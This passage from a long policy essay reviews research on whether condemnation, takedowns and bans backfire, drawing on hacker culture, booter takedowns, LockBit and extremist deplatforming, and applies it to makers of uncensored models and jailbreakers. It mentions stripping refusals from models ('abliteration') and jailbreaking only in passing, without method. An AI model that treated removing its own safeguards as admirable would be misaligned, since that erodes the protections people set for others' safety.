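Most of the people in these experiments were students, schoolchildren or members of the public. None of the researchers above recruited people who build or modify AI models. Participants typically read one message from a stranger about something they hadn't thought about much, then filled in a questionnaire minutes later. A maker of uncensored models may have spent years on the work and may read a dozen attacks on it in a week.

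Brehm's theory suggests that such people should react more strongly, because reactance grows with the importance of the freedom. Schumpe and Leander report a pilot study consistent with this. When they stressed the bad consequences of a harmful behaviour, people who were only loosely committed to their goal became less willing to engage in it, while those who were highly committed became more willing. Schumpe and Leander suggest that people may take an action's bad consequences as a sign of how well it serves the goal they care about. A warning might therefore deter a hobbyist who has uploaded one model but make a veteran more determined. However, this was a pilot, and the behaviour it studied was not publishing software.

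Commitment can also weaken the urge to defy. Someone who has heard every argument against uncensored models, and has an answer to each, may find another denunciation boring. A developer with a company also has far more to lose than a student in a laboratory experiment, who risks nothing by defying a prohibition. Sherman's defiance theory likewise allows that condemnation may not provoke defiance in people with strong bonds to those who judge them.

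Politics may matter too. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) describes two experiments, with 240 and 259 participants, in which conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by environmental appeals, whatever pictures went with them. People who already associate AI safety with censorship might similarly feel threatened by even a tactful statement on the subject.

The evidence from patients is encouraging but hard to apply to AI developers. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, a meta-analysis of 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients, found that highly reactant patients did better when therapists gave them less direction, by a large margin of .79 standard deviations. But patients and therapists usually both want the patient to get better. Health advice is generally meant to benefit the person who receives it, whereas release norms mostly protect strangers. A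 developer could accept that a model is dangerous to other people and still see no personal reason to hold it back.

Schumpe and Leander recommend giving committed people another way to reach the same goal. In one set of experiments, thrill-seekers became less willing to support political violence when researchers offered them a peaceful but exciting form of activism. Jailbreakers who enjoy the challenge might likewise accept a public contest to break a model's safeguards. It is harder to think of a substitute for someone who wants anybody to be able to run a model without restrictions.

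## What happened when hacker communities were condemned or prosecuted

The students in reactance experiments rarely stood to gain a reputation by defying anybody, but hackers might. The word "hacker" covers both programmers who write free software for one another and people who break into computers, and the two groups have long admired similar things. In *Hackers* (1984), the journalist Steven Levy described a code that says information should be free and authority deserves mistrust. It also says people should judge hackers by the quality of their hacking and ignore degrees and job titles. The programmer Eric Raymond later compared hackers to societies in which people gain rank by giving things away. Someone who solves a hard problem and publishes the answer earns more respect than someone who keeps it private.

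An arrest can improve a hacker's reputation. In 1986 Loyd Blankenship, who called himself the Mentor, wrote a short essay for the hacker magazine *Phrack* soon after police arrested him. It included the line "My crime is that of outsmarting you," and hackers were still quoting the essay decades later. Kevin Mitnick spent about five years in custody after the FBI caught him in 1995. Supporters handed out "Free Kevin" stickers, and after his release he made a career as a security consultant.

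But hackers don't admire everyone the police arrest. They look down on "script kiddies", who run attack tools they couldn't have written. By that standard, someone who uses a ready-made tool to strip the refusals from a popular model has done nothing impressive, even if Congress condemns it. Weidmann has a better claim to respect, because he wrote such a tool and gave it away.

### The revolt over a 32-digit key

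In February 2007, a member of a forum about copying video found a 32-character key that helped unlock nearly all the high-definition film discs then on sale. For weeks it attracted little interest outside technology blogs. AACS LA, which licensed the discs' copy protection, arranged for new discs to use a different key, and in April its lawyers began ordering websites to take the old one down.

Most sites complied with the letters at first, according to Stanford University's *Impact*, a student project on the affair. The Tech's *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007) adds that hardly anyone noticed the letters until news of them reached Digg, a site where users voted on stories. On 1 May Digg received a letter too, and its staff deleted posts containing the key. Users responded by posting it faster than the staff could delete it. According to Princeton CITP's *Digg Users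 Revolt Over AACS Key*, Digg's whole front page was links to the key for a time. That night Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, gave in and posted the key himself.

A Google search for the key found 9,410 pages on the afternoon of 1 May, before the revolt, and more than 700,000 within a week. These counts are rough. Writers Write's *HD-DVD Processing Code Spreads Despite Attempts to Stop It* (2007) reported 57,200 pages on 2 May, up from 32,000 earlier that day, while another search that morning found nearly 300,000. Even the lowest of these is more than three times the 1 May figure, so the key clearly spread because of the attempt to suppress it. It is less clear that the lawyers' letters alone would have spread it. They had been going out for two weeks, and the sharp rise came when Digg deleted its own users' posts.

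The numeric key became better known than the person who found it. A musician who sang it on YouTube had more than 45,000 plays within days, while the finder kept a pseudonym and hardly featured in the coverage. The revolt shows that suppression can multiply copies without much raising the standing of whoever made the original.

It also did little harm to the film studios. Using the key took special software and some skill, and pirated copies of the films were already online. Healey (2007), in *AACS Diggs a hole*, asked the chairman of AACS LA why he had bothered to pursue a key that would soon be useless on new discs. The chairman replied that he wanted to limit copying until then, and to show that his group would not stand by while people attacked its system. If the second aim was to discourage hackers, it failed, because they had extracted the replacement key by 17 May, a week before the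 first discs that used it reached the shops.

### Why that key was so easy to defend

In Princeton CITP's *Why the 09ers Are So Upset*, the computer scientist Edward Felten tried to explain the anger. He wrote that internet users hated censorship and often responded by copying whatever was under threat. This time it was an integer, and people who knew some mathematics thought it absurd that a company could own one. (AACS LA's legal claim was narrower. The digital-rights group EFF explained that it argued the key was part of a device for getting round copy protection.) Posting the key also did almost no damage. Felten thought this made it ideal for civil disobedience, because people could join thousands of others in breaking a law they despised, in a case where the law looked especially silly.

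It was also easy to join in. The Irish Times' *Cracking the DVD code* pointed out that the number was shorter than the sentence describing it.

The film industry had already been through something similar with DeCSS, a 1999 program that broke the protection on ordinary DVDs. The studios won a lawsuit against the hacker magazine *2600*, which removed the program from its website. Other people then published the code as haiku and on T-shirts. The T-shirts became famous, but the number of web pages offering or linking to DeCSS fell over 26 months around the lawsuit. The pages that remained increasingly carried the code in forms a computer could not run directly, more as a protest symbol than as a tool.

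A large open-weight model is much harder to turn into a slogan than the key, because a protester can't paste it into a comment. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 would take up about 750 gigabytes, some 47 billion times as much space as the key. Size is less of an obstacle to spreading small uncensored models. One with 8 billion parameters can be compressed to around five gigabytes, less than many high-definition films, which people were already sharing in 2007.

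Supporters of open weights have a free-speech grievance, and a ban on downloading models would probably provoke many of them to make copies. But a protester who reposts an uncensored model gives strangers something they can use immediately, perhaps for fraud. Some people who would happily have worn the AACS key on a T-shirt might hesitate to repost one. A jailbreak prompt is more like the key, since it can be very short and the company can respond as AACS LA did, by changing its safeguards.

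### Arrests, takedowns and advertisements

As with banned books, one famous case can't show how often suppression backfires. Researchers have better evidence on booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. For $10 to $20 a month, a customer can flood someone's internet connection with junk traffic until it stops working. Many customers are teenagers, and the victim is often an opponent in an online game.

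In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured what happened after the police and others intervened. They counted attacks around the world using decoy computers that booters unknowingly enlisted. They also collected the running totals that booters displayed on their own websites, which showed large falls at the same times.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019. It allowed for the steady growth of the market and for seasonal changes, such as the rise in attacks during school holidays. They looked for periods when attacks fell well below what the model predicted, and found that five of these followed events that booter users would have known about:

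| Event | Attacks compared with prediction | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack network, and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

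This method is better at finding successes than backfires, because the researchers started from the falls and worked back to the causes. The table also omits events that weren't followed by a significant fall, such as the April 2017 sentencing of a British teenager whose booter had reportedly carried out 1.7 million attacks. Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases had no consistent effect, and cautioned that something they didn't know about might have caused the falls.

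The study found one apparent backfire. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, presumably as revenge. But the Netherlands had been receiving only about 2% of the world's attacks, so a rise of that size would add roughly 3% to the global total, which still fell by 21%.

The longest fall in the table followed a decision by Hack Forums, then the largest hacker forum, to close its booter section. The forum did so after its owner spoke to an FBI agent. Customers lost a convenient place to find booters, compare notes and reassure one another that booting was all right. Payment companies also had some influence. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite.

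Drug markets may react differently. Collier and colleagues cite research by Isak Ladegaard, who found that sales on hidden online drug markets seemed to rise after a high-profile sentencing. One possible reason is that potential customers learned where to buy drugs from news of the case, much as readers discovered little-known authors through the most publicised book bans.

### Telling newcomers that it is illegal

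Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried a gentler approach by buying Google advertisements to tell people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign ran from late December 2017 to June 2018.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the United States, where nobody saw the advertisements. They set both countries' attacks at 100 in June 2016 and measured how fast each series grew. In 2017 the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British slope fell to −0.1, meaning that attacks on the UK had stopped growing. Growth resumed a few months after the advertisements ended.

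The advertisements probably worked on newcomers. Booter users tended to tell one another that their hobby was harmless and more or less legal, and someone searching for a booter for the first time might have believed it. An advertisement that corrects a mistake about the law also gives people little to boast about. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) estimate that the British campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but they note that similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

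A critic of uncensored models can't copy this message, because publishing such a model is generally legal. Sharing evidence of how people have used a particular model might have a similar effect, if newcomers assume that only novelists and researchers use it.

### The takedowns get bigger and the effects do not

In December 2022, police forces in several countries seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest booters, taking about half the market offline. It was the biggest operation of its kind so far. The NCA had also set up fake booters and warned people who registered that they were breaking the law. The aim was to make customers suspect that any new booter might belong to the police.

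Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police plan the operation, found that global attacks fell by 20 to 40%, for about six weeks at most. More than half of the seized sites came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but attracted 80 to 90% fewer visitors than before. When the police seized another 13 addresses in May 2023, all the booters returned, typically within two days, and the number of attacks barely changed.

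*Taking Down Booters*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers, says that after the first wave of takedowns, attacks sometimes recovered to above their old level. The market had been growing for years before the police intervened, so this rise doesn't show that the takedowns backfired. An earlier study, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), also found only a temporary reduction in attack traffic after the FBI's operation of December 2018, using data from a large internet exchange and two internet providers.

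The police did seem to change some minds. Vu and colleagues saw customers in forums and chat channels become less confident that they were safe, and some operators left the business.

These results apply better to web applications that run on uncensored models than to models that people can download. Like a booter, a web application has to stay online, attract customers and take their money, and the police can interrupt any of these. But the police can't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded, so a six-week disruption would help defenders mainly if it came before the first release.

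Booters are also a poor test of whether condemnation makes people heroes. Daniel Thomas, one of the researchers, said in an article by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation that booting was "not a well-regarded practice", and thought this made the market easier to disrupt. The customers are script kiddies, whom other hackers despise. Being sentenced for running a booter is unlikely to impress people who admire skill, so these studies don't rule out that condemnation would raise the standing of someone hackers already respected.

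### How police embarrassed LockBit

LockBit, probably the most active ransomware group in the world in 2023, had far more standing to lose. Its programmers wrote software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and rented it to affiliates, who carried out the attacks and kept most of the ransom. The group depended on its reputation because affiliates had to trust it with their identities and their share of the money, and victims had to believe it would keep its word after they paid.

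In February 2024 the NCA, the FBI and other agencies took over LockBit's systems. LockBit's website had used a grid of tiles to name victims and count down to the publication of their stolen files. The police kept this design rather than putting up the usual official notice, and filled it with information about LockBit. One tile promised to reveal the identity of the group's leader, LockBitSupp. When the countdown ended, the police teased him about his car and said he had "engaged with law enforcement", which implied to his associates that he was an informer.

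In May 2024 the police named LockBit's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. He had been so sure of his anonymity that he once offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. The police also showed that working for LockBit often paid badly. The Hacker News (2024) reports that 39 of the 119 affiliates who had begun negotiating with victims apparently never received a ransom. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes how the agencies revived LockBit's site again in September 2024, with another countdown, to announce further arrests and sanctions.

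Showing that Khoroshev couldn't protect his affiliates' names and might be talking to the police condemned him by LockBit's own standards. That was more damaging than calling him wicked, which would have told his affiliates nothing new and which they might have taken as praise for his success.

LockBit shrank quickly. By May 2024, its average number of monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. GBHackers (2024) reports that the number of active affiliates fell from 194 to 69. The group had a new website within a week of the takeover, but padded it with old victims and other groups' attacks.

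The NCA says it ruined LockBit's reputation among criminals. It may be right, but the figures are its own, and ridicule was only part of the operation. The police also seized servers, obtained keys that let victims unlock their files, and arrested people. Affiliates may have left because they feared arrest or needed software that worked. Khoroshev was also losing standing before the police acted. Two leading Russian-language crime forums banned him in January 2024 after a dispute over money.

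The damage to LockBit lasted longer than that from any booter takedown, but it wasn't permanent. In May 2025 an unknown hacker broke into LockBit's systems, left a message saying that crime is bad, and leaked the group's negotiations with victims. LockBit still released a new version of its software that September, and the security firm Check Point identified about a dozen organisations it attacked that month. Computing's *Lockbit takedown coordinator wins OBE in New Year honours* reports that the British lead of the 2024 operation to dismantle the group received an OBE in the 2026 New Year honours.

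Critics of an uncensored model could use part of this approach by testing its maker's boasts. If removing the refusals has made the model worse at reasoning, publishing test results might lower hobbyists' respect for the maker more than a speech about responsibility would. But criticizing the model's quality could also help the maker improve it. And users of a downloaded model don't have to trust its maker nearly as much as LockBit's affiliates had to trust Khoroshev, so damage to the maker's reputation may matter less to them.

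### The argument for calling it dull

The police and the press often give criminals a better reputation than they deserve. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that people describe almost every cybercrime as a "sophisticated attack", even very ordinary ones, because it suits them. For example, a company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the thief was brilliant, but this description also makes the thief look more skilled.

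Most cybercrime work is unglamorous. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2021), contrast the exciting image of hacking with the industry that has grown up around it. According to a summary of an earlier version of the research on the blog Pelican Crossing (2020), people join because cybercrime seems cool and end up maintaining servers at all hours and answering impatient customers. Other hackers don't admire them for it. Most earn very little money and build no reputation, according to Collier's *The Secret Weakness of Cyber-Criminals* (2021). They are more likely to leave because of burnout than because of the courts, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*.

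The researchers conclude that the police should stop presenting cybercrime as the work of dangerous geniuses, because that image attracts recruits. They also conclude that the police should try to make the work even more tedious, for instance by repeatedly breaking the servers that somebody then has to repair. Vumetric's *Career Choice Tip* (2020) calls this "boring them out of business".

The argument fits what is known about hackers, who respect skill more than trouble with the law. Denying that someone has shown any skill should therefore hurt more than calling them a menace. But the researchers mainly documented that the work is dull, and did not test whether hearing this puts people off. The British advertisements don't test it either, because they warned people about the law rather than boredom. Teenagers may also doubt police who tell them that crime is boring.

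Officials who talk about AI could still avoid praising the people behind reckless releases. Members of Congress who watch a demonstration of an abliterated model may conclude that its maker is extraordinarily clever, although abliteration is now easy. Saying that it is easy would be accurate and would give the maker less to boast about, but it may also encourage attempts by people who had assumed they lacked the skill.

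Calling the work dull wouldn't suit every case either. Jailbreakers often enjoy the puzzle, and will know that an official who calls it tedious has never tried it. If a release gives attackers a new ability, as GLM-5.3 may have done, playing it down could leave defenders unprepared. Burnout is also less likely to drive away makers of uncensored models than the staff of a booter, because a hobbyist can upload a model in an evening and do no further work on it. Someone running a paid role-play service, however, has customers who complain when it breaks.

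## What happened when extremist movements were condemned or removed from platforms

Violent extremists are condemned more than hackers, and platforms have banned many thousands of them, so researchers have often studied how they respond. The comparison with AI developers concerns only how groups react to disgrace and exclusion. Publishing an uncensored model is not morally comparable to planning a murder, and AI developers don't share extremists' aims.

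### How killers become "saints"

A loose network of channels on the messaging app Telegram, usually called Terrorgram, honours far-right mass murderers as "saints". *The Lineage of Violence* (Lewis, Farrell-Molloy and Macklin, 2023) dates the custom to March 2019, when a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and his admirers began depicting him in the style of a religious painting. They later gave the title to other attackers, including some from decades earlier. By 2020 a list of 50 names was circulating, and in 2021 some channels began publishing calendars of anniversaries.

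The custom has precedents. The Nazis made a martyr of Horst Wessel, an activist whom communists reportedly killed in 1930, and an American neo-Nazi newsletter praised racist murderers in the early 1980s. Macklin, in *Terrorgram*, describes how the Terrorgram channels made this an explicit competition by urging readers to outdo earlier killers, and thinks the competition appeals particularly to people who want fame.

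Some admirers copied the people they admired, a step that the experiments on authenticity and the tests of Sherman's theory never measured. In 2022 a man attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and about two-thirds of his manifesto was identical to the Christchurch attacker's. Later that year a man who killed two people in Bratislava thanked Terrorgram in his manifesto, and its members promptly declared him a saint. But researchers examined these cases because an attack had happened. Far more people must have read the same channels and done nothing, and some of the attackers might have killed anyway.

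It is less clear that condemnation contributed much to the saints' standing. They look like an extreme case of subcultural capital, since the group honours exactly what outsiders find most repellent. But governments and newspapers condemn practically every mass murderer, so their condemnation can't explain why the network honours one and not another. In 2024 a Turkish teenager who had taken part in Terrorgram chats and written that he wanted to be a saint stabbed five people outside a mosque. Members applauded him but refused him the title because he wasn't white. They had already listed Jim Jones as a saint, though he was a cult leader with no clear connection to white supremacy, apparently because so many people died at his instigation. The network seems to award standing for killing, subject to its own racial rules, and to assume that outsiders will be disgusted.

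Hostile coverage also helps extremist movements by giving them material to use. Lewis and colleagues describe a propaganda film that reused old news footage, and fact sheets that directed readers to articles and documentaries about each attacker. The journalists presumably meant to inform or warn people, but someone who only wanted pictures and a biography could still use their work despite its disapproving tone.

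Withholding this material doesn't necessarily prevent the veneration. After the Christchurch attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, refused to say the gunman's name, and the country's main news organisations agreed to limit what they reported from his trial. His admirers still venerated him as a saint. He had posted plenty of material online himself, and they had their own channels for spreading it.

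Britain banned the Terrorgram Collective as a terrorist organisation in April 2024, and that September American prosecutors charged two people they described as its leaders. Macklin thought it was too early to judge the effect of either step. He expected the arrests to disrupt the network in the short term but noted that a ban is harder to enforce against people abroad.

### What a ban does to the public's attention

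The evidence about social media bans is much better, partly because researchers can compare what happened before and after the date of a ban. Even so, according to *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, a 2025 study, academics don't agree on whether bans work. Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different people.

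The broadest study, *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024), examined the general public's attention to 101 influencers who were subject to 165 bans by YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter between 2016 and 2021. The influencers included politicians, white nationalists and the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. The study measured attention through Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which should reflect interest in a banned person wherever that person has gone. It compared each influencer with others who were banned later.

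After 12 months, a ban had reduced Google searches for the influencer by an estimated 63% and Wikipedia views by 43%. The declines were larger for influencers who were already famous and for those banned for spreading misinformation.

At first, though, attention jumped. Part of the jump probably came from whatever the influencer had done to provoke the ban, because interest was already rising the month before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate of the fall cautious, because a scandal should raise later attention if it has any effect. The estimate could also be biased the other way. The influencers in the comparison group were later banned themselves, and if they were becoming more notorious, the comparison would exaggerate how far attention to the banned influencers fell.

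Attention is also different from standing. Somebody who searches for a white nationalist may loathe him, and an influencer's remaining followers could admire him more even as public attention to him fell by two-thirds.

### The audience and the core

On six occasions, Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi worked at Meta, which owns Facebook, so they had the individual user records needed to see what followers do. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), they followed 26,359 people who had been in the organisations' audiences and still had accounts.

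These people had been seeing about 4.9 hateful posts a day, as judged by Facebook's software. After the removals they saw nearly half a post less per day, a fall of roughly 10%. They also saw less hateful material from people outside the banned organisation, so deleting the leaders' own posts explains only part of the fall.

By contrast, the people who had viewed the leaders' posts most often at first saw and posted more hateful content after the removals, and interacted more with one another. A study of only these users in the first few weeks would have shown a backfire. But within two months, they too were seeing and posting less hateful content than they would have without the removals.

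Thomas and Wahedi take the early anger as a sign that the closest followers had nowhere else to go, since otherwise they would have left Facebook at once. But their data covered only Facebook, so some of the later decline might be due to followers who had found the leaders again on another site. The study also covers only six removals, and outsiders can't check the individual records because Meta does not share them.

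A similar split appeared in 2022, when a public campaign condemning Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment, led internet companies to stop serving it. In a paper republished by HackerNoon, Anh Vu, Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson found that activity and the number of active users fell by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half the core members stayed. The disruption also drew in newcomers, whose posts grew more toxic during their first few weeks. The forum was unreliable for several weeks, until the campaigners lost interest and it came back.

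### People who move to another site

Banned communities often rebuild elsewhere, and several of the more discouraging findings come from studies of those who moved. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues followed two communities that left the discussion site Reddit for their own websites in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020). One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump that Reddit had sanctioned for violent comments and later restricted. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who called themselves involuntarily celibate, which Reddit had banned.

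The researchers collected more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They used Google software to estimate which were toxic, and traced 8,937 users who had kept the same name on the new site.

| Change after the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | −55% | −73% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |
| Posts by a typical traced user | −43% | −31% |
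| Toxic share of posts about the group's usual targets | +42% | no clear change |

The second and third rows can both be true because heavy users were more likely to move, which raised the average even though most of them posted less than before. Newcomers also arrived more slowly at both sites.

The worrying result is in the last row. Among r/The_Donald users traced to the new site, the toxic share of posts rose by about 32%, so the increase wasn't only due to milder users staying behind. But Reddit's staff didn't enforce its rules there, so people may have posted things they had previously kept to themselves, without having become more extreme.

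If posts fall by 55% while the toxic share rises by 42%, the number of toxic posts still falls by about 36%. This estimate is rough because the researchers measured toxicity only in posts that mentioned the group's usual targets. Whether the change is an improvement depends on which danger is being considered. Fewer abusive posts probably mean less abuse for their targets to read, but that would be little comfort if one of the people who remained was more likely to commit a murder.

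In *Banned* (2021), Tamar Mitts, a political scientist at Columbia University, studied people who moved from Twitter to Gab, a social network that removes almost nothing. She identified 30,444 people with accounts on both. Twitter suspended 2,200 of them between September 2020 and February 2021, and 745 of these were posting on Gab. She used software to rate how hateful their Gab posts were. Over the 90 days after suspension, the average rating was about 17% higher than before.

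Hate was rising across Gab during this period, which included a presidential election and the attack on the US Capitol, so Mitts also compared the suspended users with users who had kept their Twitter accounts. The extra rise over 90 days was only about 6%, too small to distinguish from chance. When she compared them with users who had been posting similarly hateful material, it was about 11%, with weak statistical evidence. The results were stronger over 30 days, at roughly 10% and 17% respectively. Suspension probably did make these people's posts more hateful for a while, but the 17% figure for 90 days overstates the effect.

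The other two-thirds of the suspended users weren't posting on Gab during the study. Some may have moved to other sites, and some may have stopped posting. Mitts's results describe the people who kept posting publicly, who are the most likely to be angry.

Other studies suggest that a ban can make people more loyal to the platform they move to. Millions of conservatives joined Gettr, another alternative to Twitter. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) found that users banned from Twitter were more likely to stay active on Gettr than users who could still use both. The two groups posted similar content, so the banned users seem to have been more committed but not noticeably more extreme.

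The closest example in this research to condemnation as an honour is Gab. Its users treat a ban elsewhere as a rallying cry and build a community around shared persecution, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. *Whack-a-Mole No More* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025), a review of Mitts's later book on 114 extremist groups, reports the related argument that recruiters seek out banned users because they are resentful. Makers of uncensored models could appeal to a banned developer similarly. But if everyone on a site has been banned from somewhere, a ban doesn't make anyone stand out, though it may show that they belong.

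### When bans make little difference

In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right, and the site was offline for about six weeks. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) analyzed the browsing records of 112,705 people and found that Parler's users spent more time on similar sites instead (*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*).

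This seems hard to reconcile with the large falls in attention to banned influencers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people came across the material in different ways. Many people who saw Alex Jones on Twitter hadn't gone looking for him, and they stopped seeing him there once the site banned him. People who used Parler had chosen to be there, so they looked for a substitute.

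Shared beliefs may also help a group re-form after a ban. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compared two communities that Reddit had banned. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory were much more likely than members of a forum for mocking fat people to rebuild their old network of contacts on a new site. Effective accelerationists, who share a set of beliefs, might hold together better after a ban than people who had only liked the same role-play model.

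People who want an uncensored model usually have to search for one. Most users of these models are therefore probably closer to Parler's audience than to the people who stumbled on Alex Jones, and many would look elsewhere if Hugging Face deleted its copies. The size of the remaining audience also matters less than it does for a political movement. A hate group loses potential recruits and donors when its casual followers leave, but a model's maker can still publish the next model without them, and a fraudster needs only one copy.

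### Removal cuts reach, but condemnation may widen it

All these studies are about removal, which makes people or their work harder to find. Hugging Face's block on GPT-4chan was a removal of this kind. A speech in Congress or a critical report leaves the model available and may tell thousands of people that it exists. The 63% fall in searches is therefore not an estimate of the effect of condemnation.

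Most of the bans made the news, so their targets suffered public disgrace as well as lost reach, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Temporary bans may help, because people got their accounts back afterward. Attention still fell about as much as it did after permanent bans. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues speculate that influencers who got their accounts back behaved more cautiously to avoid another ban. If so, the threat of punishment restrained them even though they could reach their audience again. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large difference between the two kinds of ban.

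Reddit's "quarantine" is closer to plain condemnation, because it leaves a community open but puts a warning in front of it. Earlier studies summarised by the same researchers found that quarantined communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but members' racism and misogyny did not decline for long. These findings seem to mildly support warnings as a way to influence bystanders, although quarantine also removes a community from Reddit's search results and front page, which alone could explain why fewer newcomers arrived.

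Extremists seem to care a great deal about reach. Mitts told Wang (2025), in *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, that groups organise on small, permissive platforms but keep posting milder material on the big ones to reach the public. When Facebook banned the far-right group Britain First in 2018, the group lost a page with more than 1.8 million followers and never attracted as many on Gab or Telegram. The fact that extremists tone down their posts to avoid bans suggests that they don't see a ban mainly as an honour.

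### When a newspaper attacked the Ku Klux Klan

The Ku Klux Klan is the classic example of a group whose reach grew after it was condemned. In September 1921 the *New York World* ran a three-week series exposing the Klan's violence and finances, and many other newspapers reprinted it. Congress held hearings the next month, and the Klan's leader, William Simmons, later boasted that "Congress made us". The Klan had about 100,000 members at the time of the hearings, by common estimates, and perhaps a million a year or so later.

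Simmons had a motive to say so, since it made his enemies look foolish. The Klan had also hired professional recruiters in 1920 and paid them a commission for each new member, so it was already growing quickly. The exposé may have added to this growth, because sympathetic readers in other parts of the country learned from it that the Klan existed.

Another scandal did the Klan far more damage. In 1925 a jury convicted D. C. Stephenson, its most powerful figure in Indiana, of murdering a woman he had abducted and raped. The Klan's membership in the state collapsed, though feuds and corruption also contributed. Like the exposure of LockBit's leader, the conviction discredited a leader by standards his own followers professed, since the Klan claimed to defend women's honour.

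In *The inadvertent consequences of al-Qaeda news coverage* (2019), the economist Michael Jetter tried to isolate the effect of publicity on al-Qaeda's attacks. When natural disasters elsewhere reduced American television coverage of the group, it carried out fewer attacks the following week. He estimated that one extra minute of coverage in a half-hour broadcast led to about one more attack. The coverage was unfriendly, so disapproval evidently did not cancel out what al-Qaeda gained from the attention. But al-Qaeda planned its attacks partly for publicity, and people who publish models for practical reasons may care much less about being on television.

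*Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes* (Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís, 2026) used the weather in a similar way to study far-right protests in Germany between 2015 and 2019, whose dates the organisers had fixed in advance. Pleasant weather brought larger crowds and more attention from newspapers and social media, and more hate crimes followed. This is good evidence that visibility matters, but it can't separate the effect of newspaper coverage from that of the larger crowds.

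Neither study varied how strongly the coverage condemned anyone. Koopmans and Olzak came closer in an older study, *Discursive opportunities and the evolution of right-wing violence in Germany* (2004). They distinguished how visible right-wing violence was in the media, how much public reaction it drew, and how far that reaction treated it as legitimate. All three affected the later rate of violence against particular groups. Condemnation would seem to have opposing effects, since it adds to the reaction but makes the violence look less legitimate. Wahlström and Törnberg point out in *Social Media Mechanisms for Right-Wing Political Violence in the 21st Century* that such results date from before social media, when extremists depended much more on newspapers to learn what others thought of them.

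### The case for withholding attention

If publicity helps extremists even when it is hostile, journalists and officials might do better to say less. Joan Donovan and danah boyd, who study media manipulation, call this "strategic silence". They cite American Jewish organisations that asked newspapers to ignore George Lincoln Rockwell, the leader of the American Nazi Party, and asked their own members not to confront him. Rockwell depended on angry crowds to get into the news, so this "quarantine" deprived him of much of his publicity.

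For *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), Whitney Phillips interviewed dozens of journalists who had covered far-right trolls. Many worried that their critical stories had helped the trolls. Phillips suggested that journalists wait for a tipping point, when a story has already spread beyond the group it started in. Before then, most readers of a report will probably be hearing of the group for the first time. Afterwards, staying silent no longer protects anyone and leaves the group's own account unanswered.

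The same test works fairly well for AI. Nobody could have kept GLM-5.3 quiet, because Z.ai announced it publicly and the press was waiting for it. But a researcher who finds that an uncensored model with 200 downloads gives unusually good help with fraud could report the model to Hugging Face privately and publish the findings without naming it.

Silence is difficult to organise, however. Rockwell's opponents had to persuade only a limited number of editors not to cover him, whereas anyone with an account, including a model's maker, can now make the model famous. Bystanders also learn nothing about the norm from silence, and a company can't defend itself against a danger that nobody has mentioned.

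The case for bans is stronger than the case for silence because a ban doesn't need everyone's cooperation. Ryan and Mulhall, writing for the anti-racist group HOPE not hate, quote Donovan's observation that banned figures lose the "amplification power" they had on large platforms. Critics who want to limit a model's reach may therefore achieve more by persuading its hosts to drop it than by denouncing its maker. But a loud campaign for removal could publicise the model for weeks while people can still download it.

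## What happened to AI developers and jailbreakers after they were condemned

Critics have condemned a few AI developers by name, and some of those developers have been in public view long enough to show how their careers went. The cases from 2022 to 2024 are dated, because the models involved were far weaker than today's and hosting sites had fewer ways to restrict a file.

Most of these cases do not support the idea that condemnation raises standing, because either the person's standing did not rise after the condemnation or something else explains the rise better.

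### GPT-4chan

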